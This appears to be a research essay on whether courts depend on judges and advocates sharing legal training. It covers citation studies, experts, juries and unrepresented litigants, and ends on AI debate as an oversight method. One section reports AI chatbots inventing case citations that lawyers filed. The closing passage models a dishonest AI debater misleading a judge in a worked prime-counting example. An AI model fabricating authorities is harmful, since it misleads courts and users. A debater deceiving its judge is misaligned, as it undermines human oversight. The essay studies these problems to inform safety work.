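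American appellate judges also have law clerks, often recent law graduates, who research the law and draft opinions. In the 1970s Thomas Marvell interviewed judges and staff at a state supreme court. Several clerks told him that they hardly used the briefs, or used them only as a place to start (Bennardo and Chew, *Citation Stickiness*, 2019).

Judges may research the law on their own, but the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct prohibits them from investigating the facts of a case. A judge may not, for example, drive to a junction to look at the traffic lights. One reason is that the parties can't dispute evidence they don't know the judge has seen. Another is that judges are presumed to be experts only on law. The law professor Amanda Frost gives a further reason for letting judges research the law, which is that precedents bind everyone, so two litigants shouldn't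 be able to escape one by agreeing not to mention it.

### Who chooses the questions

American courts also limit how judges may use their knowledge of the law. Under the principle of party presentation, the parties decide which issues the court resolves. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). A jury had convicted Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, under a statute against encouraging noncitizens to stay in the country unlawfully. She appealed, arguing among other things that the statute didn't cover what she had done.

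The appeals court invited three outside groups to argue whether the statute was overbroad, a question she had never raised. A statute is overbroad if it punishes so much protected speech by other people that courts will not enforce it against anyone. The appeals court decided that the statute was overbroad, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the appeals court had abused its discretion by taking over the case in this way.

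Pohlman (2022) notes that neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had vacated a decision on this ground before. The Court called the principle "not ironclad". Bexis (2021) points out on the Drug and Device Law blog that judges have departed from it mostly to protect people without a lawyer.

Party presentation and *iura novit curia* can be reconciled because the parties choose the questions, but the judge doesn't have to accept either side's answer. In *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991), the Supreme Court held that once an issue is properly before a court, the judge can apply the correct rule even if neither party proposed it. A judge can therefore correct both lawyers on what a statute means, but has much less room to intervene when both are arguing about the wrong statute.

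There is a good argument for the restriction, though, because even a judge who knows the law can get it wrong. When a court relies on reasoning that nobody argued, the parties never get to criticise it, and Michael Abramowicz and Thomas Colby warn that this can lead to mistakes the parties would have caught. Asking both sides for further briefs on the new point largely avoids the problem but takes time.

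### How much law courts find for themselves

Bennardo and Chew measured how often courts cite cases that the parties didn't cite. From each of the 13 federal appeals courts, they took the first 25 appeals of 2017 that met their criteria, 325 in all. Each appeal had ordinary briefs from the two sides, no briefs from outside groups, and a published opinion signed by a judge. They compared the cases cited in each opinion with those cited in the briefs. They call a citation "sticky" if it appears in both a brief and the opinion.

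| Starting from | Number | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cases cited in opinions | 7,552 | 49 percent were in at least one side's brief, including 21 percent in both sides' briefs |
| Cases cited in briefs | 23,479 | 16 percent were in the opinion |
| Cases cited by both sides | 4,276 | 38 percent were in the opinion |

Just over half of the cases cited in the opinions were not in the briefs. The proportion varied widely. One opinion cited 33 cases, 31 of which were not in any brief, and another cited 11 cases, all of which were in the briefs.

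The 16 percent figure is low partly because the briefs cited about three times as many cases as the opinions did. A court that took every citation from the parties would still have used only 32 percent of theirs. Courts also skip arguments that they don't need to decide, though when Marvell allowed for this in his study, the share rose only from about a sixth to a fifth. The 38 percent figure is more surprising, because the opinions had ample room for the cases that both sides cited, but the courts left most of them out.

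Other studies also found that judges cite authorities that the briefs did not. At Marvell's state court, 48 percent of the authorities in the opinions had appeared in the briefs. In a study of 30 opinions from the federal appeals court in Boston, the figure was 35 percent. William Manz found a much higher figure, 74.5 percent, for the US Supreme Court's 1996 term, although he also counted briefs from outside groups.

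### Four explanations for the other half

Bennardo and Chew say they can't tell why the overlap is so low, but their experience as clerks suggests that nearly all the additional cases come from research by judges and their staff. If so, judges do check the law for themselves, as the argument from shared training supposes. But if the judge's own expertise were responsible, we might expect the overlap to vary with experience, and it didn't in any consistent way. Judges visiting from another court, who presumably knew less of the local case law, shared 49 percent of their citations with the briefs, compared with 50 percent for the court's own judges. Perhaps the clerks do similar research whoever the judge is.

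Poor briefs could also explain the figures. In 1950 Arthur Vanderbilt, the chief justice of New Jersey, reported that 82 percent of his court's opinions cited at least one New Jersey case that the briefs had missed. He considered four out of five briefs inferior. But he was trying to draw attention to the failings of the state's lawyers, and an opinion can cite an extra case even when the brief left out nothing important. To the extent that he was right, judges could at least repair bad arguments because they did not depend on the lawyers to tell them the law.

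Another explanation is that many citations are routine. Nearly every appellate opinion states the standard of review, and clerks can paste in a paragraph with the court's usual cases, though hundreds of others would do equally well. Opinions that cited the most cases (47.5 on average) shared 45 percent of them with the briefs, compared with 60 percent for those that cited the fewest (7.9 on average). This is roughly what we would expect if long opinions contained more routine citations, although judges who do more research may also cite more of what they find. We can't infer from a pasted citation whether anyone checked the advocates' claims.

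If the explanation is that judges and advocates don't agree very well on which law is relevant, that would damage the argument from shared training. The first step of that argument is that their shared doctrine helps courts decide acceptably. If they had learned the same doctrine, they should presumably rely on many of the same cases, and the figure of 38 percent makes it harder to believe that they do.

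But lawyers can agree on a rule and cite different cases for it. Susan Nevelow Mart ran the same search in six legal databases and found hardly any overlap among the first ten results, so two people who agree on what matters could still find different cases if they used different databases.

A later study suggests that citation overlap is a rather poor measure of shared training. *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts* (Kirschenfeld and Chew, 2021) compares 1957, 1987 and 2017 at a single federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. The overlap between briefs and opinions rose over time, as Hannon and Robbins (2022) note in their *Preface to Legal Communication & Rhetoric*, even though some scholars thought that keyword searching might make people's ideas of the law less uniform. In 1957 lawyers found cases through printed digests that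 sorted them under standard headings, which these scholars thought had kept everyone's idea of the law fairly uniform.

It seems unlikely that judges and lawyers had less training in common in 1957. More probably, better tools later helped them find the same cases. This explanation is tentative because the data cover only three years from one court, but it gives us less reason to infer weak agreement from low overlap.

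The figures support the claim that courts can find the law without the advocates, but they don't show how often doing so changes a decision. We would learn more by recording whether the extra cases stated a rule that the briefs had missed or got wrong.

### Fabricated citations

Since 2023, courts have faced a different kind of test, because lawyers and litigants have filed briefs citing decisions that AI chatbots invented, complete with plausible names and citations. In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a supposed federal appeals decision that did not exist. Software built for lawyers also makes errors. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues put the error rate of leading legal research tools at between 17 and 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

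The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material fabricated by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving a lawyer for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 so far. Most of the other American entries involve people representing themselves.

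Other countries have the same trouble. Law360 Canada (2026) counted 211 nonexistent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026.

Some of the penalties are severe. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, one brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, and the lawyer kept filing false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, as The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes.

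The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints part of another New York decision, from April 2026. The lawyer swore that she had manually compared her citations with the original sources. The judge called this obviously false, because checking any of the fabricated citations by hand would have instantly exposed it as fake. He fined her $2,500.

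An invented case is easy to expose because a citation gives the decision's location, usually by volume, series of law reports and page. The reports and databases are supposed to contain every published decision, so a case that can't be found there or anywhere else under that name almost certainly doesn't exist. Someone can check this in a minute without knowing any trademark law. There is no comparable register for checking whether a traffic light was red.

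Both opposing lawyers and judges can also check a brief's citations. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which the opposing lawyers reported that a key case seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air". In Louisiana in May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. himself caught seven quotations in a brief that were either missing from earlier decisions or misrepresented. When an opponent makes the accusation, the judge can look up the source instead of having to decide which lawyer seems more trustworthy.

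The Louisiana case also shows that a judge who can check a claim can assess it separately from the person making it. Edwards fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of his motion, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A judge who could only choose which speaker to believe would have had good reason to disbelieve everything this lawyer said. Charlotin told the reporters that lawyers who file invented citations sometimes still win, because they were right on the merits.

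Most misleading legal arguments are harder to expose than an invented case. In Illinois, the opposing lawyers eventually found 14 citations that did not support the brief's claims, but they had to read the decisions to find them. The table below orders such problems by roughly how much the checker needs to know.

| Problem with the argument | What it takes to expose it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
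| The quotation isn't in the case | Searching the text |
| The case doesn't support the claim | Reading and understanding the decision |
| The lawyer left out a more relevant case | Research, or knowing the area already |
| The case resembles this one only superficially | Legal judgement |

Shared training matters very little for the problems in the first two rows and a great deal for those in the last two. The argument about the leaked police file, which relied on *Liparota* and left out *International Minerals*, is an example of the fourth row. Catching the fabricated citations depends mainly on the collection of decisions that everyone can search, and a judge with no legal education and a good database could have caught most of them. This is somewhat encouraging for AI debate, because it is much easier to give a judge a trustworthy collection of sources than a legal education.

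The collection has to be trustworthy. The judge in *Mata* attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his own opinion as a warning. The two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, initially loaded the fake decision's text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. According to the UNC Law Library, they removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspect citations. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a case about disciplining a lawyer who had also cited fake cases.

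Judges also sometimes fail to check. In *Payne v. State*, Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI, and records two fabricated cases. Georgia's supreme court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

The UNC Law Library points out that we see only the invented citations that someone caught and a court reported. We therefore can't use the counts to work out what proportion courts catch. The counts could be rising because people are filing more invented citations, because judges and opponents have started looking for them, or both. Checking every citation in a random sample of briefs would give a better idea of how common they are.

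### When judges depend on counsel

Researching a whole area of law takes much longer than looking up one citation. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge for decades, wrote that judges have "very little time to spend on each case" and badly need the advocates' help. A judge with a full docket will probably check the claims the two sides dispute and accept much of the rest without checking it.

The problem is worse when a generalist judge hears specialists. Suppose a lawyer who has practised only tax law for thirty years argues that a payment is exempt. The judge can check that the section the lawyer cites says what the lawyer claims. But an exception might be in a section a hundred pages away, or in a regulation the judge has never needed. An opposing specialist will often point it out. If the opponent misses it or has no interest in raising it, the judge may not know to look for it.

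Bennardo and Chew's figures are weak evidence that judges do even more of their own research on technical subjects. Only 42 percent of the courts' citations in 15 patent appeals came from the briefs, but 15 opinions are too few to show a pattern, and most patent appeals go to a court that hears them constantly.

There is some evidence that experienced lawyers influence which precedents judges use. *The Value of Precedent* (Moyer, Collins and Haire, 2013) examined 86 civil appeals that the federal appeals court in Chicago decided between 2005 and 2007. The researchers identified 814 instances in which a brief discussed a precedent by name or quoted it, and recorded whether the court followed, rejected, merely listed or ignored that precedent. About a fifth of the lawyers were appearing before that court for the first time, and nearly a tenth had appeared there more than twenty times.

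The court was less likely to use a precedent in the way a lawyer proposed if the lawyer was new to the court, even when the lawyer's client won. There was also some sign that the court was more likely to treat an experienced lawyer's precedents favourably even when the client lost. Because the court's opinions guide later cases, a lawyer can lose a case and still influence the law.

The judges may have been deferring to reputation, or experienced lawyers may choose better precedents. In the second case, even a judge who checked everything would use their precedents more often. Moyer and colleagues could not randomly assign lawyers to cases, and they studied only one court. Under either explanation, the judges' view of the relevant law depended partly on who was arguing, even though everyone involved had been to law school and could search the same databases.

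## Courts where the shared training is missing

Courts often hear disputes in which a key participant has no legal training or needs training in another field. A judge may have to choose between two toxicologists' conflicting testimony, jurors may have to return a verdict, and a tenant may have to argue her own case against her landlord's lawyer. If good adjudication depends on shared training, courts should do worse in these disputes, and how much worse they do would suggest how much adjudication depends on that training.

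### Choosing between experts

Learned Hand, later one of the most admired American judges, described the problem with expert witnesses in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. An ordinary witness tells the jury what happened. An expert supplies general truths drawn from specialised experience, such as how much arsenic kills a person, which the jury then applies to the facts. Hand asked how jurors could judge between two experts who contradict each other about these truths, when both rely on experience the jurors lack and the court needed experts only because the jurors lacked it.

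Saks (2023) calls this the expert dilemma and points out that judges face it too. They are supposed to keep unsound testimony from the jury, so they have to be able to recognize it. Legal training doesn't obviously help them do that. Haack (2003), in *Trials & tribulations*, recalls a scene in George Eliot's *Middlemarch* in which Mr Chichely asks how a coroner can judge evidence without legal training. The doctor, Lydgate, replies that legal training only makes a man more incompetent on questions that require another kind of knowledge.

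In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the law professor Scott Brewer imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Each group has heard the other's reasons and remains unconvinced. Someone suggests having a dozen people who aren't mathematicians listen to both groups and decide. This seems like a terrible way to check the proof, but American courts do something very similar when scientists disagree in front of a jury.

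Brewer argues that people who can't assess the science choose between scientists by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He thinks they would need to understand the aims and methods of science to avoid an arbitrary choice, and most judges and jurors lack that understanding. Their choice is therefore "epistemically arbitrary", meaning they have no adequate reason to think it leads to the truth. A verdict that relies heavily on such a choice is often arbitrary too, and the court then fails to give the parties what Brewer calls intellectual due process.

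An arbitrary choice in this sense could still be right more often than not. Perhaps experts who are correct find it easier to sound confident under questioning. Jurors who went by demeanour would then do better than chance, even if they couldn't justify relying on it. But jurors who can't tell which expert is right are supposed to find against the party with the burden of proof, so the other side's expert may only need to confuse them.

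### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful than Brewer. He asks whether a novice who has no time to become an expert can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of expertise, signs of bias, and track records. This evidence is easiest to use when one expert is a fraud or incompetent, but in a well-funded lawsuit both are likely to be skilled.

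Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. A statement can be esoteric because the novice doesn't understand the words, or because they understand the words but can't assess the claim. Definitions solve only the first problem. A juror who learns that a teratogen is something that causes birth defects will understand the claim that a drug is a teratogen, but still won't know whether it is true.

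The experts' arguments can also provide indirect evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a juror who can't tell whether the answers are any good might still reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. But when both experts are skilled, both will have answers to everything. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone coached the witness well, and credits Brewer with the point that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it.

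Arguments are more useful if the disagreement depends on something the jury can check. For example, one toxicologist may have tested a blood sample that spent two days in a hot car. The opposing expert can explain in a sentence why this matters, and the jury can decide whether it happened.

Agreement from other experts is only good evidence if they didn't all get their opinion from the same place. Goldman shows this with Bayesian probability. Let H be the claim that a drug caused an injury. How strongly one expert's belief supports H depends on this ratio:

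> P(the expert believes H, if H is true) / P(the expert believes H, if H is false)

If the two probabilities are 80 and 20 percent, for example, the ratio is 4, and learning the expert's opinion should multiply the odds of H by 4. If a second expert also believes H, this should multiply the odds by a further ratio:

> P(the second believes H, if the first does and H is true) / P(the second believes H, if the first does and H is false)

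A second expert who is equally reliable and reached her opinion independently contributes another factor of 4, for a total of 16. If she believes whatever the first expert believes, she agrees with probability 1 whether he is right or wrong, so her agreement adds nothing. The same is true if she agrees only 40 percent of the time, as long as she is equally likely to agree when he is right and when he is wrong.

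Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions can still add evidence when they aren't independent, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and that choice would be some evidence that the leader is reliable.

The experts who testify in court are a poor sample of expert opinion, because a party with enough money can consult ten specialists and call only the two who support its case. As Haack notes, the US Supreme Court complained in 1858 that "opposite opinions of persons professing to be experts may be obtained in any amount".

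Credentials mainly help to exclude impostors, since two skilled experts will both have impressive ones. They show only that someone has mastered what their field accepts. If analysing bite marks is an unreliable way to identify people, even a highly qualified analyst will be unreliable.

Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A difference like that should matter to jurors. But in most trials each side pays its own expert, so both experts have a reason to exaggerate. A bias that affects a whole field is even harder for outsiders to notice.

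Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can check now can become one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, we can conclude that she knows something we don't, even if we don't understand how she makes them. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Track records could separate even two highly skilled experts if one had a better record.

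But jurors can't collect this information themselves, as Goldman concedes. Many expert opinions are also never independently tested. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, quotes a judge who asked an expert witness for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction, but those convictions may only show that he was persuasive.

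When both experts are skilled, a juror often has little to go on beyond the parts of the dispute that are easy to check. Goldman rejects complete scepticism because novices may be able to check experts' track records, but he accepts that a novice's situation is often daunting. A 2024 reply to him, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, recommends giving up on the problem.

### Judges as gatekeepers

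American judges try to spare juries some of these choices by excluding unreliable experts. From 1923, the main test came from *Frye v. United States*, which asked whether the principle behind the evidence had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts with a broader inquiry into whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically sound. It suggested that judges consider:

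- whether the theory or technique is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong, and whether anyone has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

None of these is necessary or sufficient on its own. According to *Expert Testimony* in Issues in Science and Technology, *Daubert* and two later decisions established the judge as gatekeeper of the testimony a jury hears. Some states have adopted the *Daubert* approach, while others still use *Frye*.

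In *Daubert*, two children with birth defects and their parents blamed Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published human studies, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply the new test.

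Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the appeals court's second opinion, admitted that he and his colleagues were largely untrained in science and no match for the witnesses. They affirmed the judgment for the manufacturer again. *Peer Review and Publication* (Haack, 2007) notes that Kozinski considered publication a significant sign that research met the minimum standards of good science, while acknowledging that it doesn't guarantee trustworthy testimony. None of the families' experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal. The court was partly relying on what other scientists would accept, much as the old test had.

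Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned in *Daubert* that he didn't know what falsifiability meant in this context, and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. He seems to have been right. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported having a gatekeeping role, but only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4 percent of error rate. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance.

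Falsifiability and error rate are the criteria that would help judges assess a method themselves. Peer review and general acceptance let them rely on other scientists, which requires less knowledge of science. But a judge who struggles to explain falsifiability over the telephone might still recognise an untested theory when a lawyer points one out. The survey is also 25 years old, and judges have had plenty of practice applying *Daubert* since.

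More recent evidence is mixed. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a survey of judges who had attended courses at a national training college. On average, they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, although this doesn't show that they excluded the right evidence. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* reports interviews with 41 judges in a state that uses *Frye*. The general reputation of a type of forensic evidence strongly influenced these judges, who often didn't understand that evidence.

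Beecher-Monas argues that many judges avoid the science and use convenient rules with little scientific justification. She says they therefore exclude evidence that scientists consider uncontroversial and admit evidence with no scientific basis.

### Economics in antitrust cases

If judges struggle because they don't share the experts' knowledge, teaching them some of it should help. Antitrust law, which deals with monopolies, cartels and anticompetitive mergers, is a good area in which to test this. Whether a merger is legal often depends on whether it would raise prices, and each side hires economists to argue that question.

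In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Baye and Wright examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. Federal trial judges made most of these decisions, and administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission made the rest. Baye and Wright classified a decision as economically complex if it contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economic expert". They also checked whether the judge had taken a basic economics course from the organisation whose earlier courses Ash, Chen and Naidu studied.

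Since nobody has a list of the correct answers, Baye and Wright measured the quality of decisions by how often someone appealed. Appeals cost money, and parties with their own economists should be fairly good at noticing when a judge has got the economics wrong. These are the unadjusted figures:

| Decisions | Number | Appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Economically complex | 222 | 50.5 percent |
| Economically simple | 492 | 26.2 percent |
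| By judges with economics training | 97 | 22.7 percent |
| By judges without it | 617 | 35.5 percent |

After Baye and Wright controlled for the year, the region and the types of case and plaintiff, complex decisions were still about 10 percentage points more likely to face an appeal. Training reduced appeals by about 10 points in simple cases, although the estimate was only marginally significant with these controls. Training had no detectable effect in complex cases. A judge's previous experience of antitrust cases made little difference.

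Baye and Wright conclude that some antitrust cases are too complicated for generalist judges, and that basic training helps only with the simpler ones. This seems plausible, because a two-and-a-half-week course can explain what a monopoly price is but won't teach anyone to find the flaw in a regression. Richard Posner, an appeals judge who wrote a leading book on antitrust economics, thought it unrealistic to expect an average judge or juror to understand every criticism of an econometric study, even if an econometrician explained it skilfully. In a survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24 percent thought judges usually understood the economic issues.

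The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Complex cases probably involve more money, which gives the loser more reason to appeal. They may also be more evenly balanced, so even a judge with a doctorate in economics might face more appeals in them. Judges chose whether to take the course, and those who did may have been better judges already. Controlling for their political party, antitrust experience and postgraduate degrees barely changed the results, but this doesn't fully solve the problem.

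The finding about training in complex cases is also very imprecise, since trained judges wrote only 97 of the decisions, many of them in simple cases. Training could have helped as much in complex cases as in simple ones, or made things worse. So the study gives some reason to think that sharing a little of the experts' knowledge helps judges, but we don't know in which cases it stops helping.

### Juries

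Lay juries are the most serious objection to the claim that courts work because of shared legal training. Jurors in criminal cases decide whether people go to prison, and almost none of them have been to law school. If acceptable decisions required judges and advocates to share legal training, we would expect jurors to decide very differently from judges, and worse.

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 American criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partially repeated the study with trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges recorded their own verdict before they heard the jury's. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, gives this breakdown of both studies, leaving out trials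 in which the jury couldn't reach a verdict:

| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 65.6 percent | 64.1 percent |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14.2 percent | 12.8 percent |
| Only the judge would convict | 17.9 percent | 17.6 percent |
| Only the jury convicts | 2.3 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Total agreement | 80 percent | 77 percent |

Judges and juries agreed at about the same rate in both studies, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that complicated facts or law made a difference. They think judges need less evidence than juries to convict. Kalven and Zeisel had also concluded that jurors understood the evidence, but they had only the judges' opinions, whereas the later study also asked jurors and lawyers.

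Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to consider values outside the law. For example, jurors might acquit a man who hit his daughter's stalker, even though they understand the law of assault. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) examines this idea in more detail.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Judges and juries would agree often even by chance, because both convict most defendants, so agreement of 77 or 80 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 1950s data, judges would have convicted 83.5 percent of defendants and juries convicted 67.9 percent. If each had picked verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 62 percent of the time.

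Judges and juries can also agree on the wrong verdict. Both may believe the same mistaken eyewitness, for instance. Spencer shows how to estimate accuracy from agreement anyway, without assuming that the judge is right. Suppose judges and juries are each correct with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

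Agreement of 77 percent means that *p* is either about 87 percent or about 13 percent, and Spencer assumes the higher figure. The 1950s data give a *p* of 89 percent. He thinks both estimates are probably too high, because judges and juries hear the same evidence and are likely to share some mistakes. For example, if each were right only 75 percent of the time but they shared slightly more than half of their mistakes, they would also agree in 77 percent of cases.

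We can't tell from this whether legal training makes people better at deciding facts, so Spencer also compared judges with juries, using statistical models that require stronger assumptions. In the 2000–2001 trials, he estimated that judges were more accurate by 2 or 5 percentage points, depending on the model, with standard errors of 6 and 5 points, so the difference could easily be zero. Juries seemed less likely than judges to convict an innocent person, but he still estimated that juries convicted about a quarter of the defendants who weren't guilty.

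These estimates come from only 290 trials, and researchers didn't choose the four places to represent the country. They still count against the view that legal training is necessary for finding facts well. Besides their legal training, judges have much more experience of trials than jurors, and probably more education. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) accepts that federal judges would almost certainly score above average in general intelligence, but considers the belief that they are better at finding facts exaggerated at best.

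### What jurors share with witnesses

Defenders of the argument from shared training can reply that jurors have common ground with the people they most need to understand. A juror who hears that a man ran out of a shop with a bag knows what the witness means, and has years of experience with people misremembering things. Goldman similarly argues that someone who didn't see a crime can still find out whether an eyewitness was there, how far away they stood and how good their eyesight is.

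Trained lawyers also do a lot of work before the jury decides. They determine which questions matter, object to misleading evidence and expose contradictions in the testimony of each other's witnesses. The judge excludes some evidence and explains the law, so the jury doesn't have to work out whether a confession is admissible or what counts as burglary. The judge can also end a case without a verdict if no reasonable jury could find for one side.

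This is a good reply, but it narrows the original claim. Jurors and witnesses share ordinary experience, which they did not need law school to acquire. The first step of the argument therefore seems right about questions of law, which courts mostly keep away from jurors. On questions of fact, the person deciding may need common ground with the witnesses more than with the lawyers.

We can't easily tell how much the lawyers' screening contributes, because we have no comparable set of jury trials without it. The jury studies cover ordinary criminal trials, so they also don't show how well jurors handle the kind of evidence that antitrust judges can't follow. The screening is also limited by the judge's understanding of the evidence. A judge can easily recognise that a defendant's old conviction for theft may prejudice the jury, but may not know that a forensic method has a high error rate.

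### People without lawyers

In many American civil cases, at least one side has no lawyer, so the judge shares legal training with only one side or with neither. In *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur combined the results of earlier studies of lawyers' effect on the outcomes of civil cases. People with lawyers did better, but the advantage varied enormously in size between studies and may partly reflect lawyers choosing stronger cases.

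Lawyers know substantive law, the rules that determine who should win, as well as court procedures and how to deal with the people who work in the court. Sandefur found that in the kinds of case researchers had studied, knowledge of substantive law explained surprisingly little of lawyers' advantage. Lawyers made the most difference when they helped people through procedures that are simple for a lawyer, and when their presence helped courts follow their own rules.

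In an eviction case, a tenant with a good defence can lose automatically because she didn't file an answer in time, and nobody considers the defence. A lawyer would have filed the answer on time. If the case reaches a hearing, the judge may let the landlord's agent describe repairs without producing records. A lawyer would object, and the judge, who knows the rules of evidence, would probably ask for the records.

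Knowledge of substantive law still matters, but the judge already has most of it, so a tenant who describes the broken heating may benefit from a rule she has never heard of. This fits the second step of the argument from shared training, that judges can often work out the law for themselves. But a judge can't do much for someone who missed the deadline and never appeared.

Sandefur's result also applies only to the kinds of cases covered by the studies she used. The law on unpaid rent is usually much simpler than patent law, and a lawyer's knowledge of doctrine presumably matters more when the doctrine is difficult.

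More surprisingly, judges in busy courts don't always apply their own rules, which they know, unless someone in the room would notice. So shared training seems to help partly by letting the advocates check the judge. A page of instructions could cover much of the procedure and help a tenant file the right form, but telling a judge that she is breaking her own rules takes more confidence.

### How strong a precondition

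Of the three possible meanings of "precondition", the evidence best fits the one in which shared legal training helps but can be replaced. Juries are good evidence that the person deciding the facts doesn't need the training, as long as trained people handle the law. The training also seems to contribute to good decisions rather than merely accompany them, because people without lawyers lose cases they could have won.

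Jurors and judges may still need some shared understanding with the people giving evidence. Jurors usually have it with eyewitnesses, and judges have it with lawyers. But both may lack it when two economists disagree about a regression. American courts can appoint their own expert for this reason, but no judge did so in any of Baye and Wright's 714 decisions. We also know least about how often courts decide these expert disputes correctly, since the studies of juries cover ordinary crimes and the antitrust study can only count appeals.

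## Whether a judge must understand the debaters' concepts

A juror who hears two economists disagree about a regression usually can't tell which of them did it properly. The judge of an AI debate might often be in the same position. Supporters of debate think this need not matter, because the two AI systems can keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge has to decide only one small point.

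Whether they are right depends on what we expect of the judge. Consider again the patient whose two radiologists disagree about a shadow on a scan. We could expect the patient to do any of these:

- Grasp the concept "malignant", so that they can tell malignant shadows from harmless ones in general.
- Apply the concept in one case, perhaps by seeing that this shadow has a ragged edge after a radiologist explains why ragged edges matter.
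- Verify a consequence in familiar terms. If one radiologist predicts that the shadow will be wider in three months, the patient can compare two measurements.

In a concept gap, the debaters use a concept that the judge can't grasp in the time available. The judge can seldom apply the concept but may still be able to verify a consequence of it. Anyone who thinks debate works across a concept gap therefore has to show that verifying a consequence is enough.

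### One path through a tree

Recursion means narrowing a debate step by step to one disputed sub-claim, which the judge then decides. *AI safety via debate* illustrates this with the problem of counting prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. Here is a small version.

There are six primes from 1 to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are seven, and the judge has time to test only one number. The dishonest debater has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The honest debater picks the half with the false count, and they repeat this until a single number is left.

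| Range in dispute | Dishonest debater's count | Dishonest debater's counts for the two halves | True counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 |

The judge never sees the last column. They only check that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then test whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 times 5, the dishonest debater loses. Putting the extra prime elsewhere wouldn't have helped, because it has to be in one half or the other at every split.

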